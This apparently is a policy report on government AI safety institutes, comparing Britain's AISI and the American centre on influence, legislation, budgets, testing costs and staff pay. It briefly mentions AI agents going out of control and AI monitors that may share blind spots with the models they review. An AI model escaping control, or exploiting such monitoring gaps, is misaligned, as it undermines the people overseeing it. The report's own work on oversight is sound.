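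This could support the White House's case, since scientists several levels below the decision-makers are easy to ignore. But if The Information's Commerce source is right, Kratsios and Cairncross had already been helping to run the centre for about two months when the controls came, and Cairncross took part in the Mythos discussions. The centre therefore had direct access to the White House but still had little effect on what happened. It probably needed someone in the discussions whose job was to present its results, and colleagues who wanted to hear them.

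The system cards (safety documents) for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities but, according to Transformer, list none from the American centre. A developer that includes an outsider's finding has at least taken it seriously, so by this measure AISI has had more visible influence on American companies than the American government's own testers.

The cards are an incomplete record, because developers write them and choose what to mention. They would also leave out classified findings, which may make up more of the American centre's work than of AISI's. AISI should find more because it has several times as many staff as the American centre, but staffing alone can't easily explain why the cards mention several findings from AISI and none from the American centre.

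AISI earned these mentions while it was still in the science and technology department, before the move towards the prime minister. Its skill and long relationships with developers therefore explain them better than its place in government does. The American comparison supports this, since moving a weak institute to a more senior part of government doesn't make it useful to developers.

AISI's influence is easier to see inside the British government. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Burnham based his November warning to MPs on AISI's research. AISI first found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it put the doubling time at under five months. In the same appearance, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

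This is strong evidence that AISI affects what the prime minister thinks and puts on the agenda, but weaker evidence that it affects decisions, because a committee and a promise of international talks commit the government to little. Britain also hasn't had to choose, as the US has, whether to let a powerful model stay on the market or block it.

The letter that Burnham asked AISI to publish also does not prove that the institute is independent, because its warning supported his own policy. A prime minister who wanted to reassure investors could have kept the letter private. AISI's independence will be properly tested when it finds something that the government would prefer not to announce, such as a serious danger in a product that a ministry has just bought.

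An institute can have both influence and independence if different rules cover its private advice and its published results. Senior staff can work close to the prime minister or president and advise in confidence, while the institute publishes its test results under rules that politicians can't change at short notice. In 2026 the American centre seems to have lost control of its publications without gaining much influence in return.

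### A founding law

The executive branch created the American centre, and Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop notes. A commerce secretary can therefore rename it, rewrite its mission or, in principle, close it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said at the hearing with Kratsios that it was unhealthy for every administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". Kratsios agreed that Congress should put the centre into law.

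Obernolte introduced a bipartisan bill to do so on 18 June 2026 (U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363). The amended text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days of the bill becoming law. The centre would stay in NIST, at least at first. The bill would also require a study of whether to move the centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency there, and whether it needs more powers. Testing would remain voluntary for companies, and the centre couldn't regulate them, according to a summary by Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation.

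The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise the authorised budget and one to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. He said the right figures weren't yet clear. Postponing these decisions helped keep the vote unanimous, but it left open how large the budget should be and how many experts the centre could hire, the two questions that matter most to a testing body.

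The bill has made little progress since. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to combine them into a single bill for a vote in December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats then won both the House and the Senate in November. If H.R. 9363 hasn't passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be introduced again.

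The change of majority is probably less of an obstacle than the calendar, because Democrats on the committee also voted for the bill. It is less certain that the parties will keep working together. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, Obernolte's Democratic partner on the wider package, may push ahead without him on the part that sets safety rules for developers. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. The White House has already supported a modest bill to give the centre a legal basis, so that looks easier to pass than a bill that gives it real authority.

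H.R. 9363 would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit people who want a stable job. The protection may not be permanent, because PRIA, another site that summarises legislation, lists a clause that would end the authorisation after five years. More importantly, a law that only establishes the centre and lists its tasks would not prevent what happened in 2026, when nobody tried to abolish the centre but the White House changed its leaders and the administration stopped its reports.

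A rival bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the decisive role to an intelligence agency, the NSA. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review each model and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing a model, but they could go ahead if the government missed the deadline.

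Developers couldn't ignore the testers under this bill, as they could under H.R. 9363. The deadline also protects companies from endless delay. But the NSA is about the worst host for open publication or work with universities. If Congress passed both bills, the centre in NIST could be left writing voluntary standards while the NSA ran the tests that determine whether a model can be released.

### Fixed terms, a duty to publish and a scientific board

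A fixed term for the director is an obvious response to the events of 2026. A five-year term would last longer than a presidential one and give candidates more reason to leave a well-paid job. But a term protects a director only if the law also limits the reasons for dismissal. The FBI director has a ten-year term, yet Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his. Presidents have often challenged legal limits on their power to remove officials, so Congress can't be sure that courts would uphold such limits for the institute's director.

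Congress could more safely require the president to give it written reasons for removing a director, and limit how long an acting head may stay. These rules wouldn't have kept Burns in the job, but they would have forced the White House to explain the decision and made it harder to leave the centre to someone who also runs the rest of NIST. The problem is smaller in Britain because AISI's directors are civil servants, whom a minister can't normally dismiss for giving unwelcome advice.

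A duty to publish would deal more directly with what happened in June. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars and share the results with the public. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a criminal could use a working attack on a model but not crash data. An AI institute therefore needs wider exceptions to the duty than a car safety agency does, and ministers could use them to hide almost anything.

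One workable rule would require the institute to publish a summary of each test within 60 days of the model's release. Officials could remove specific details that would endanger security or reveal trade secrets, but they would have to show the full version to a committee of legislators from both parties who have the right clearance.

A scientific board with academic members could check the institute's methods, compare its conclusions with the data and publish its own opinion once a year. Without such a board, officials may publish a report on time but choose an easy test or describe a bad result too kindly, and few legislators would notice. Some board members would need security clearance. A national academy of sciences or a similar body should nominate at least half of the members, because a minister who chose all of them could pick friendly ones.

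Members also have to be independent of the companies. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, raised this problem about another British body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research. Its chair was Matt Clifford, who had criticised the break-up of the science department. He had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to stay at ARIA. In her letter to Narayan, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by excluding him from particular decisions.

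ARIA has its own founding law and more freedom from ministers than AISI, but this evidently doesn't guarantee independence from industry. An institute that tests Anthropic's models should do more than have board members step out of a few meetings. It should bar anyone who works for a company it tests from sitting on its board.

### A laboratory at arm's length

A more ambitious idea is to move most of the technical work out of the government. Blair and Hague's Sentinel was a national laboratory of this sort. The American version would be a federally funded research centre run by an outside operator on a long contract, the same kind of body suggested for the classified cyber tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one for the Commerce Department. The centre would study how to measure AI models, test them for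 security risks and respond quickly to new dangers. The operator would employ the staff, so federal hiring rules and pay limits wouldn't apply in the usual way.

The best-known example is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA. NASA sets the strategic goals and the laboratory does the engineering, as it did for the Perseverance rover on Mars. The federation cites an expert panel that thought the best government sponsors decide "the what" and leave the laboratory to decide "the how". Under a similar arrangement for AI, the Commerce Department could ask whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but it couldn't choose the test or rewrite the answer.

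The proposed laboratory would work much more closely with academics than NIST can. A university could run it, the university's professors could work there without becoming federal employees, and researchers could publish and pursue long projects. The federation expects these freedoms to attract people who wouldn't join the civil service. It describes a pilot with dozens of researchers and a full version comparable to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre in NIST would oversee the laboratory and exchange staff with it.

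The laboratory would still depend on the department to renew the operator's contract, so the operator would have a reason to avoid embarrassing the department. The federation acknowledges several problems at existing centres. The Department of Energy increased oversight of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, and critics then complained of micromanagement. Observers have also questioned how openly agencies renew the centres' contracts, and some centres have drifted beyond their original missions.

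Another weakness of the proposed mission is that the laboratory would both look for security risks in American models and support American AI exports. A report that exposed a dangerous flaw could hurt those exports. The federation wrote the proposal to fit the Trump administration's AI plan, which may have been the only way to get it considered, but Congress could easily leave export promotion to the rest of the Commerce Department.

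A laboratory would also be further from the people who make decisions, and its scientists might publish excellent work that no minister reads before a crisis. The laboratory therefore needs a small office inside the government to obtain access to models, pass on urgent results and explain them. The federation's plan provides this office by keeping the existing centre, but the centre would still need a director whom the White House can't replace every few months.

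The most practical objection is the time needed to set up the laboratory. Recent centres of this type took about 18 months. NIST's cybersecurity centre, for instance, went from a first public notice in April 2013 to a signed contract in September 2014. Using an existing centre might be faster, but the federation argues that none has the right mission, which the law requires the sponsor to show before creating a new one. If the Commerce Department began in January 2027, the laboratory would probably open around mid-2028. Companies would release several generations of models before then, and the centre in NIST would have to test them with whatever independence it has.

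## What an institute costs

Wherever a government puts its institute, the money goes on staff, computing, secure premises, studies with people or in laboratories, grants to outside researchers, and administration.

| Cost | What drives it | When the institute pays |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | The number of researchers and what AI companies pay people like them | Every year |
| Computing and model use | The number of models, tasks and runs, and the length of each run | Every year, and chips need replacing after about five years |
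| Secure premises | Whether the institute holds model weights or classified data | Mostly once, then guards and upkeep |
| Laboratory and human studies | The number of participants and the need for specialist equipment | For each study |
| External research funding | How much research ministers want from universities | Every year, often under promises lasting several years |
| Administration | Security vetting, contracts, purchasing and agreements with developers | Every year |

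Secure premises are the hardest of these to provide on a small scale. An institute that tests models on the developers' own servers can work from a fairly ordinary government office, but one that holds the weights itself has to protect them from foreign intelligence services. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for such tests, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. If each chip costs $40,000 with its share of a server, 512 of them cost about $20 million. The building is probably much more expensive. The federation wants one with no connection to outside networks that could withstand an attack by another state. It cites researchers who think no existing data centre or AI company is that secure, so part of the cost would be working out how to build it.

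Studies of people can be relatively cheap. The 2025 persuasion experiments had 76,977 participants, so at an assumed $10 each for recruitment and payment they would have cost about $770,000. Biology trials cost more because they need specialist laboratories and safety staff. An institute that runs only one or two a year would do better to pay for time in somebody else's laboratory.

It is easy to underestimate how many administrative staff an institute needs. The federation would give 15–20% of posts to legal work, purchasing, computer support and general administration, and another 10–15% to leadership and policy. In total, 25–35% of employees would not be testing or studying models.

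### What governments spend

The table converts the announced budgets of seven countries to US dollars a year. Actual spending may differ.

| Country | Announced budget | US dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £240 million, probably over four years | $80 million |
| United Kingdom, extra money | £120 million, with no stated period | $54 million if over three years |
| United States | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan |
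| South Korea | 10–20 billion won a year (tentative) | $7–14 million |
| Singapore | S$10 million a year | $8 million |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | $7 million |
| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | $5 million |
| India | ₹200 million to start with | $2 million in total |

The British figures use the rate that CNA gave in October 2026, $1 to £0.7472. The Singaporean figure combines that rate with the one implied by The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted the extra £120 million to S$205.2 million. The rest use assumed round rates of 1.40 Canadian dollars, 1.50 Australian dollars, 1,400 won and 90 rupees to the US dollar. A 10% error in any of these would matter little given the gap between Britain and the others.

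Britain's £240 million comes from the government's spending review of June 2025, as reported in Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The period it covers is less certain. The government's settlement for research and development runs for four years, from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to the since-abolished science department (DSIT, 2026). If AISI's money follows the same timetable, it gets £60 million a year. But the review set day-to-day budgets for only three years, and on that timetable AISI would get £80 million a year, or about $107 million.

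The period matters more for the extra £120 million for AISI, which the government announced on 24 October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives a period for the AI Economics Institute's money ("over the next three years") but not for AISI's. Over three years, the increase would take AISI's budget from about $80 million a year to $134 million. If AISI had to spend it all in one year, its budget would triple for that year and then drop suddenly.

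Transformer wrote in the summer that AISI had "almost six times" the funding of the American centre, while other comparisons put it at eight times. Most of the difference comes from whether a federal loan is counted. Britain's $80 million is eight times the $10 million that Congress provides. The American centre also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies pay for new technology. Adding one year's share of the loan, $5 million, brings the American total to $15 million and the ratio down to 5.4. A ratio of almost six would require AISI to have nearly $90 million (about £66 million) a year, which is between the three-year and four-year estimates of its budget.

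The eight-fold ratio is better for comparing what the two governments have committed, because a loan runs out and the centre may have to repay it. The six-fold ratio better describes what each body could spend in 2026. The Federation of American Scientists put the American budget at roughly a tenth of the British one. It also listed AISI's initial £100 million next to the American centre's annual $10 million, although the £100 million was a starting fund rather than an annual budget.

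Some of the smaller budgets buy more than the dollar figures suggest, because Singapore's institute can share a university's computers and staff, and Indian salaries are much lower than American ones. But none of these countries could copy AISI for $5–8 million a year. At $250,000 a person, that would pay for 20 to 32 people, enough to check other institutes' results or test products used locally.

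### The British package of October 2026

The £120 million for AISI was part of a package of about £600 million in chancellor John Healey's Budget of 28 October. The largest item was £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million is for monitoring diseases and developing countermeasures. Another £60 million goes to a National Cyber Shield and £70 million to a centre that will look for weaknesses in important computer systems. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the industry body techUK, puts the total for AI security at £415 million, of which AISI gets a little under a third.

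Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control. AISI already studies how such agents behave, so the two bodies will probably want some of the same staff. If a government divides its AI security money among several new bodies, they may spend some of it competing with each other for staff.

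Even with the extra money, AISI's budget is tiny compared with those of the companies whose models it tests. CNA reports that Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, so it spent the equivalent of AISI's regular annual budget roughly every two and a half days. An institute doesn't have to match that spending, because it doesn't train frontier models or serve millions of customers. Still, a company can easily produce more models and features than an institute of this size can test properly.

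### The American proposals

Congress provides money in two steps. An authorisation permits an agency to spend up to a certain sum, and a separate appropriation provides the money. Congress has never authorised the American centre, but the centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. H.R. 9363 would give the centre a legal basis and authorise $20 million a year, but Congress could pass the bill and still appropriate only $10 million.

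The $20 million is a poor guide to what the centre needs. Transformer reports that the House Appropriations Committee had set a ceiling of $20 million, which a procedural rule stops the bill from exceeding. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told the hearing in July that the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year". He had withdrawn a budget amendment for that sum, which Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said she would have supported. The unintroduced Great American AI Act also has $100 million for the centre, but would give it the extra job of licensing private auditors.

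The Federation of American Scientists has a more detailed plan for an enlarged centre, CAISI+, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and then $67–155 million a year to run, for a total of $490 million to $1.05 billion over the first five years. The low end of that total is close to the £360 million (about $482 million) that Britain has promised AISI in two sums, though the British money may cover a different number of years.

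Much of the set-up money would go on a secure computing facility, which is also the easiest part to postpone. The federation suggests borrowing classified computers from the Department of Energy's laboratories at first and building in stages. This is sensible because developers seldom hand over their model weights, so an expensive facility might be underused. But a secure building takes years to finish, and a government that waits until it needs one will not have it in time. Spread over ten years, the set-up cost would be $15.5–27.5 million a year, which is more than the centre's appropriation.

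None of this will help the centre soon, because Congress still hasn't settled the budget for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. By late November, the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The government is running until 11 December on a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps spending largely at 2026 levels.

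Congress will probably pass another stopgap funding bill. The White House wants it to last until 31 March and has asked for exceptions, known as anomalies, for programmes that can't manage on last year's funding. The exceptions described in *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (Akin, 2026) are mostly for defence and space. Without an exception, the centre is likely to stay at about $10 million a year until spring. If Congress doesn't pass a funding bill by the deadline, much of the government will close for the third time this year (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

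A cut is also possible. FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027* reports that President Trump's 2027 budget request would take $993 million from NIST. That is more than half of the agency's 2026 funding, which Federal Budget IQ puts at $1.85 billion. Congress has largely ignored such requests before, and the incoming Democratic majorities make this one even less likely to succeed. The centre's budget is a very small part of NIST's, so generous legislators could multiply it at little cost, but a hostile administration could also cut it with few people noticing.

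### A budget for 100 researchers

If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including pension, office space and ordinary equipment, an annual budget of $10 million pays for 40 people and nothing else. An institute this size has to rely on developers for free access to models and on other agencies' computers and laboratories, and it can't give grants.

A larger institute with a full programme might look like this:

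- It employs 100 researchers and engineers, and 40 people in administration, security and policy, all at $250,000.
- It rents 256 chips all year for its own experiments, at $3 an hour each.
- It tests 12 models a year on 50 tasks, with 100 runs of each task. That makes 60,000 runs.
- Each hour of a run costs $10 in model use. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $10.90 an hour and GPT-6 Astra about $10.10.
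- It spends $8 million on running secure premises, $5 million on laboratory and human studies, and $15 million on grants (50 at $300,000).

These are round numbers, and a different institute could reasonably choose others. They exclude the cost of building secure premises. The table shows the annual budget, in millions of dollars, for four test lengths.

| Cost | 1 hour | 15 hours | 40 hours | 1 week |
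|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Model use in tests | 0.6 | 9.0 | 24.0 | 100.8 |
| Rented chips | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Secure premises | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Laboratory and human studies | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Grants | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Administration | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| **Total** | **70.3** | **78.7** | **93.7** | **170.5** |

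With one-hour test runs, model use is less than 1% of the budget and salaries are the largest cost. Model use starts to cost more than the researchers' salaries when runs last just under 42 hours, about as long as GPT-6 Astra typically took on Zero Energy. With week-long runs, model use makes up nearly 60% of the budget.

The totals are close to those of real plans. Up to the 40-hour column, the institute costs between $700,000 and $940,000 per researcher. The Federation of American Scientists' range is about $840,000 to $1.03 million per technical employee. DSIT reported that AISI had over 100 technical staff, so its regular budget is at most $800,000 per technical employee. At $700,000 per researcher, the $20 million in H.R. 9363 would support about 28 researchers. Obernolte's $100 million would cover all 100 researchers and the 40-hour tests, but not the week-long ones.

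The cost of testing may not rise as quickly as the models' abilities. Measurements like AISI's doubling time for cyber tasks are usually based on how long a task takes a human expert, and a model may be much faster. Newer models can also do the same work for less money, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy. But the saving lasts only while the institute keeps using the old test, and it needs a harder one once every new model passes.

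An institute can also do fewer runs. Running each task 20 times instead of 100 would cut the cost of the week-long tests to about $20 million. But 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, compared with 3% for 100 runs. Stopping early on tasks where the result is already clear, as AISI's optstop software does, loses less information than cutting runs equally across all tasks.

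The model budget leaves out the time staff spend reading the records of long runs, which could cost even more. If a researcher spent two hours on each of the 60,000 records, that would take 120,000 hours a year, or about 70 people working 1,700 hours each. They would cost $17.6 million, nearly twice as much as the model use for 15-hour tests. In practice, an institute would have another AI model read most of the records and pass a sample and the strange cases to staff. This is much cheaper, but the reading model can miss things, and if it comes from the same developer as the model under test, it may miss the same things that model would.

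### Annual and multi-year money

Canada, Australia and Britain have promised their institutes money for several years, whereas the American centre gets its money one year at a time and often late. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reports that congressional negotiators released the fiscal 2026 bill covering NIST only in January, three months after the fiscal year began. A manager who won't know the budget until January can hardly offer someone a three-year job in the autumn, let alone fund a doctoral student through a thesis. Continuing resolutions also generally prevent agencies from starting new programmes, so the centre could have trouble responding to a new kind of risk even if it had the money.

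The argument for annual funding is that legislators can stop paying for something that doesn't work and can correct a bad estimate. Estimates for this kind of testing go out of date quickly. Britain announced AISI's settlement in June 2025 and had to increase it by half 16 months later. A government that had fixed the sum for five years and refused to reopen it would have left its institute with a budget designed for much shorter tests.

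The Federation of American Scientists proposes a five-year authorisation, a multi-year appropriation with its own line in the budget, and a review by Congress's auditors after three years. The review would address much of the worry about waste. Congress wouldn't need a new mechanism to provide multi-year funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) draft spending bill for 2027 would keep $102 million for the International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, available until September 2028.

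An institute's spending on salaries, grants and buildings is predictable, and interrupting it does the most harm, so it should have multi-year funding. The cost of using models is hard to predict even a year ahead. It could be covered by a separate fund that legislators adjust every year, with a reserve for a dangerous model that appears unexpectedly. The institute shouldn't be able to spend that reserve on permanent staff, because the money needs to be available when such a model appears.

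### Payment in kind

OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new biosecurity lab up to £200 million in credits, which are prepaid use of a company's models. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’* reports that the lab will spend them on the two companies' models. At the rates in the model budget, the full £200 million (about $268 million) would pay for 40-hour tests for 11 years. That is twice the £100 million in cash the government is giving the lab.

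Comparing the credits with cash overstates their value, because the lab can't use them to pay a biologist, buy equipment or rent chips for an open-weight model. The £200 million is also a maximum. The companies presumably value the credits at what customers pay, which is more than it costs them to run the models, particularly when they have spare capacity. The credits will buy more if prices fall, but any that the lab doesn't need are worth nothing to it.

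Credits could still be very useful to a biosecurity lab. Searching large amounts of disease data for signs of a new threat may take heavy model use, and credits would let the lab try ideas that it would never risk cash on. techUK describes the offer as "credits and access", which may mean that the lab also gets models or features that ordinary customers don't. Companies restrict what their public models will answer about biology, so such access could be worth more than the credits.

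The lab risks building everything around two suppliers. Its researchers would write software for those models, learn their peculiarities and check their methods against them, so switching would become more expensive every year. The companies could then set the price once the credits ran out. They could also withdraw a model halfway through a study, or see from the lab's requests which biological threats Britain was worried about. The US government can also cut off access. When it barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, any credits for those models would have been useless in Britain. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) quotes UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, as warning that the country risked "becoming a vassal state" by relying on foreign technology. UKAI's members would gain if the government bought from them instead, but the June ban shows that the risk is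 real.

The credits are for the biosecurity initiative, not AISI, which is fortunate because AISI tests both companies' models. A developer has to give testers some free use of the model they are testing, and few people would call that a gift. But an institute that relied on donated credits for its other research would have a reason to stay on good terms with the donor, and so would a minister who had announced them. The institute should pay for its general research in cash and publicly disclose any in-kind donations it accepts.

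The contract could remove some of the risk for the biosecurity lab. It should specify how long the credits last, which models they cover and who can see the lab's requests, and require the provider to give notice before withdrawing a model. The lab should also keep its most important work running on at least one open-weight model, even if the results are a little worse. The government would find it hard to replace the credits if they stopped, because buying the full £200 million of model use would cost more than the AI Biosecurity Lab and the disease programme combined.

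## Recruiting and paying the institute's own staff

The budget for 100 researchers allowed $250,000 a year for each employee, including pension and office space. AI companies often pay more than that to someone who has just finished a doctorate. An institute therefore has to find people who will accept less money and get them through security vetting before they take other jobs.

### What the same researcher could earn elsewhere

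Company pay is the hardest to measure because much of it comes as equity (shares or the right to buy them). Equity usually vests, or becomes the employee's to keep, in stages, and employees who leave early lose the unvested part. Shares in a private company have no daily price, and employees may wait years for a chance to sell them.

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that new PhDs who join AI companies frequently receive total pay of twice the cap for most federal employees, and that senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. The cap appears to be $197,200, the highest salary that the American centre advertised in early 2026. That would put a new PhD at about $394,000 a year and a senior researcher at $986,000 or more. Both figures are rough because the federation doesn't name the companies or separate salary from equity.

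Advertised salaries are more precise but less complete. NewsBreak's *Washington, DC science & research roles with multiple $100K+ openings*, a partly machine-written summary, lists a senior research job at Nvidia at $165,000 to $370,500, depending on level. Nvidia is mainly a chip company, and the listing doesn't mention shares, so a frontier developer probably pays more in total.

The closest comparison for university pay comes from a scheme that places researchers at NIST through universities. SURA, an association of universities, offers $80,000 to $150,000 in *NIST PREP AI Computer Scientist*. The University of Maryland offers $60,000 to $120,000 for a similar placement on technical standards. Neither is a professor's salary, and professors can often earn extra from consulting.

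Legit.ng's *UK releases civil service annual salary structure by rank in 2026* gives average starting salaries in the ordinary British civil service of £49,000 at Grade 7 (senior managers and expert advisers) and £59,000 at Grade 6, one grade higher. Legit.ng is a Nigerian news site and a weak source for this, but two of AISI's base salaries, £47,355 and £61,620, are close to its figures.

The table converts pounds at the same rate as the institutes' budgets.

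| Employer | Job | US dollars a year | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Senior researcher | 986,000 or more | Probably included |
| AI company | New PhD | 394,000 | Probably included |
| Nvidia | Senior research scientist | 165,000–370,500 | Not stated |
| American centre | Technical staff | 122,000–197,000 | None |
| AISI | Technical staff | 87,000–194,000 | None |
| Universities, for work at NIST | AI or standards researcher | 60,000–150,000 | None |
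| British civil service | Grade 7 or 6 | 66,000–79,000 | None |

AISI's top technical salary is about half what the new PhD gets at a company and a fifth of what the senior researcher gets, but more than twice what an ordinary civil servant earns at Grade 7 or 6.

### How AISI sets pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) places each technical recruit on one of five levels, according to the job and the person's experience. Each level has a fixed base salary, and AISI adds a technical allowance that the employee receives as normal pay. Most offers total between £65,000 and £145,000, according to AISI's *Expression of Interest*.

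| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

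The allowance adds between 63% and 101% to the base salary. It puts these jobs outside the Digital, Data and Technology pay framework, the usual system for government technologists. AISI justifies the exception on the grounds that the work requires deep expertise in frontier AI. This lets the institute pay researchers more without raising the salaries of every civil servant at the same grade.

AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary to the pension and nothing on the allowance. A Level 7 researcher therefore gets a contribution of £21,613 a year, rather than the £42,007 that the same rate would give on the full salary.

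AISI may also find it hard to keep staff who reach Level 7, the top of its pay scale, because the civil service is bad at rewarding experience. The FDA, the senior civil servants' union, argues in *Pay progression for Senior Civil Servants is welcome* that pay systems have lacked meaningful progression for almost two decades. For 2026–27, departments can raise pay below the senior civil service by an average of up to 3.5%. A 3.5% raise would add about £5,100 to a Level 7 salary if it applied to both base pay and the allowance, or about £2,600 if it applied only to base pay. The Cabinet Office's *Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister rewards “the doers not the talkers”* announces a simpler process for managers who want to pay specialists more, which could help AISI if the Treasury supplies the money.

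Other parts of the government compete for the same people. City AM's *MoD looks to hire AI chief on £185,000* describes a Ministry of Defence job that pays more than the top of the salary range for AISI's director. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, an advert from June 2026, gives that range as £100,000 to £162,500. A director who started at the bottom of it would earn £45,000 less than a Level 7 researcher.

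The AI Security Institute (AISI) asks senior recruits for a minimum stay and doesn't mention a fixed end date. In its *Research Director* (2025), it asked for at least 12 months and was willing to consider paying more than £145,000. It expects the director to stay for three years, but neither side is contractually bound to this. Short commitments make it easier for people to try government work, but they also mean constant hiring. If technical staff stayed for two years on average, an institute with 100 of them would need to replace 50 every year.

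Technical applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews. The search for a director took about three months at most. AISI was advertising the job in early June 2026, and on 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to Henry de Zoete as director.

AISI had about 200 staff in June 2026, over 100 of them technical. A month earlier, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* gave a total of roughly 100, which probably counts only the technical staff. AISI said in August 2025 that its technical team had 100 people, so the team seems to have grown slowly since then, although rounding could hide some growth.

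AISI's careers page now lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. Irving still held his post in August 2025. Neither the page nor the job adverts explain why they left, so their departures are poor evidence that pay was too low. AISI's recruitment pages don't give a turnover rate, so they don't show how well it keeps its staff overall.

### Nationality and vetting

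Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) opens most of its technical jobs to people of almost all nationalities and offers visa sponsorship, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Non-technical staff have to meet the normal civil service nationality rules, for example by being Commonwealth citizens or having the right to live in Britain permanently.

Some technical leaders also have to meet the nationality rules. The AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Workstream Lead* offered £125,000 to £135,000 for managing research teams, with the normal nationality rules and no visa sponsorship. An American researcher could join one of these teams but probably couldn't apply to lead it through that campaign.

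Security vetting is another obstacle. All AISI staff need a basic check before they start, and many jobs require a higher level of vetting. A Counter Terrorism Check or Security Clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and Developed Vetting, for the most sensitive work, usually requires at least ten. A foreign researcher who came for 12 months would normally leave before becoming eligible for any of these higher levels.

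AISI can reduce the problem by giving newcomers work that doesn't need clearance, such as developing Inspect or testing safeguards. It can't do this for everyone, because some tests depend on classified knowledge.

The American centre employs only US citizens and normally expects them to work in person in Washington or San Francisco, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. The citizenship rule simplifies security but excludes the many foreign researchers at American universities and AI companies. Even citizens may have to wait for clearance, and neither institute's careers page gives a typical waiting time. If clearance took six months, someone on a two-year appointment would have 18 months left for classified work.

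### American hiring routes

The American centre has filled jobs through direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip part of the normal process when it has a severe shortage of candidates. NIST can send every applicant who meets the minimum requirements to the hiring manager, without scoring and ranking them or giving preference to military veterans. NIST has used the same authority for the centre's cyber and biology testers.

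The application window is short. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) was open for 20 days in February, and its *Apply on USAJobs*, a posting for a research scientist, was open for 25 days the previous December. The background checks and paperwork that follow can take much longer.

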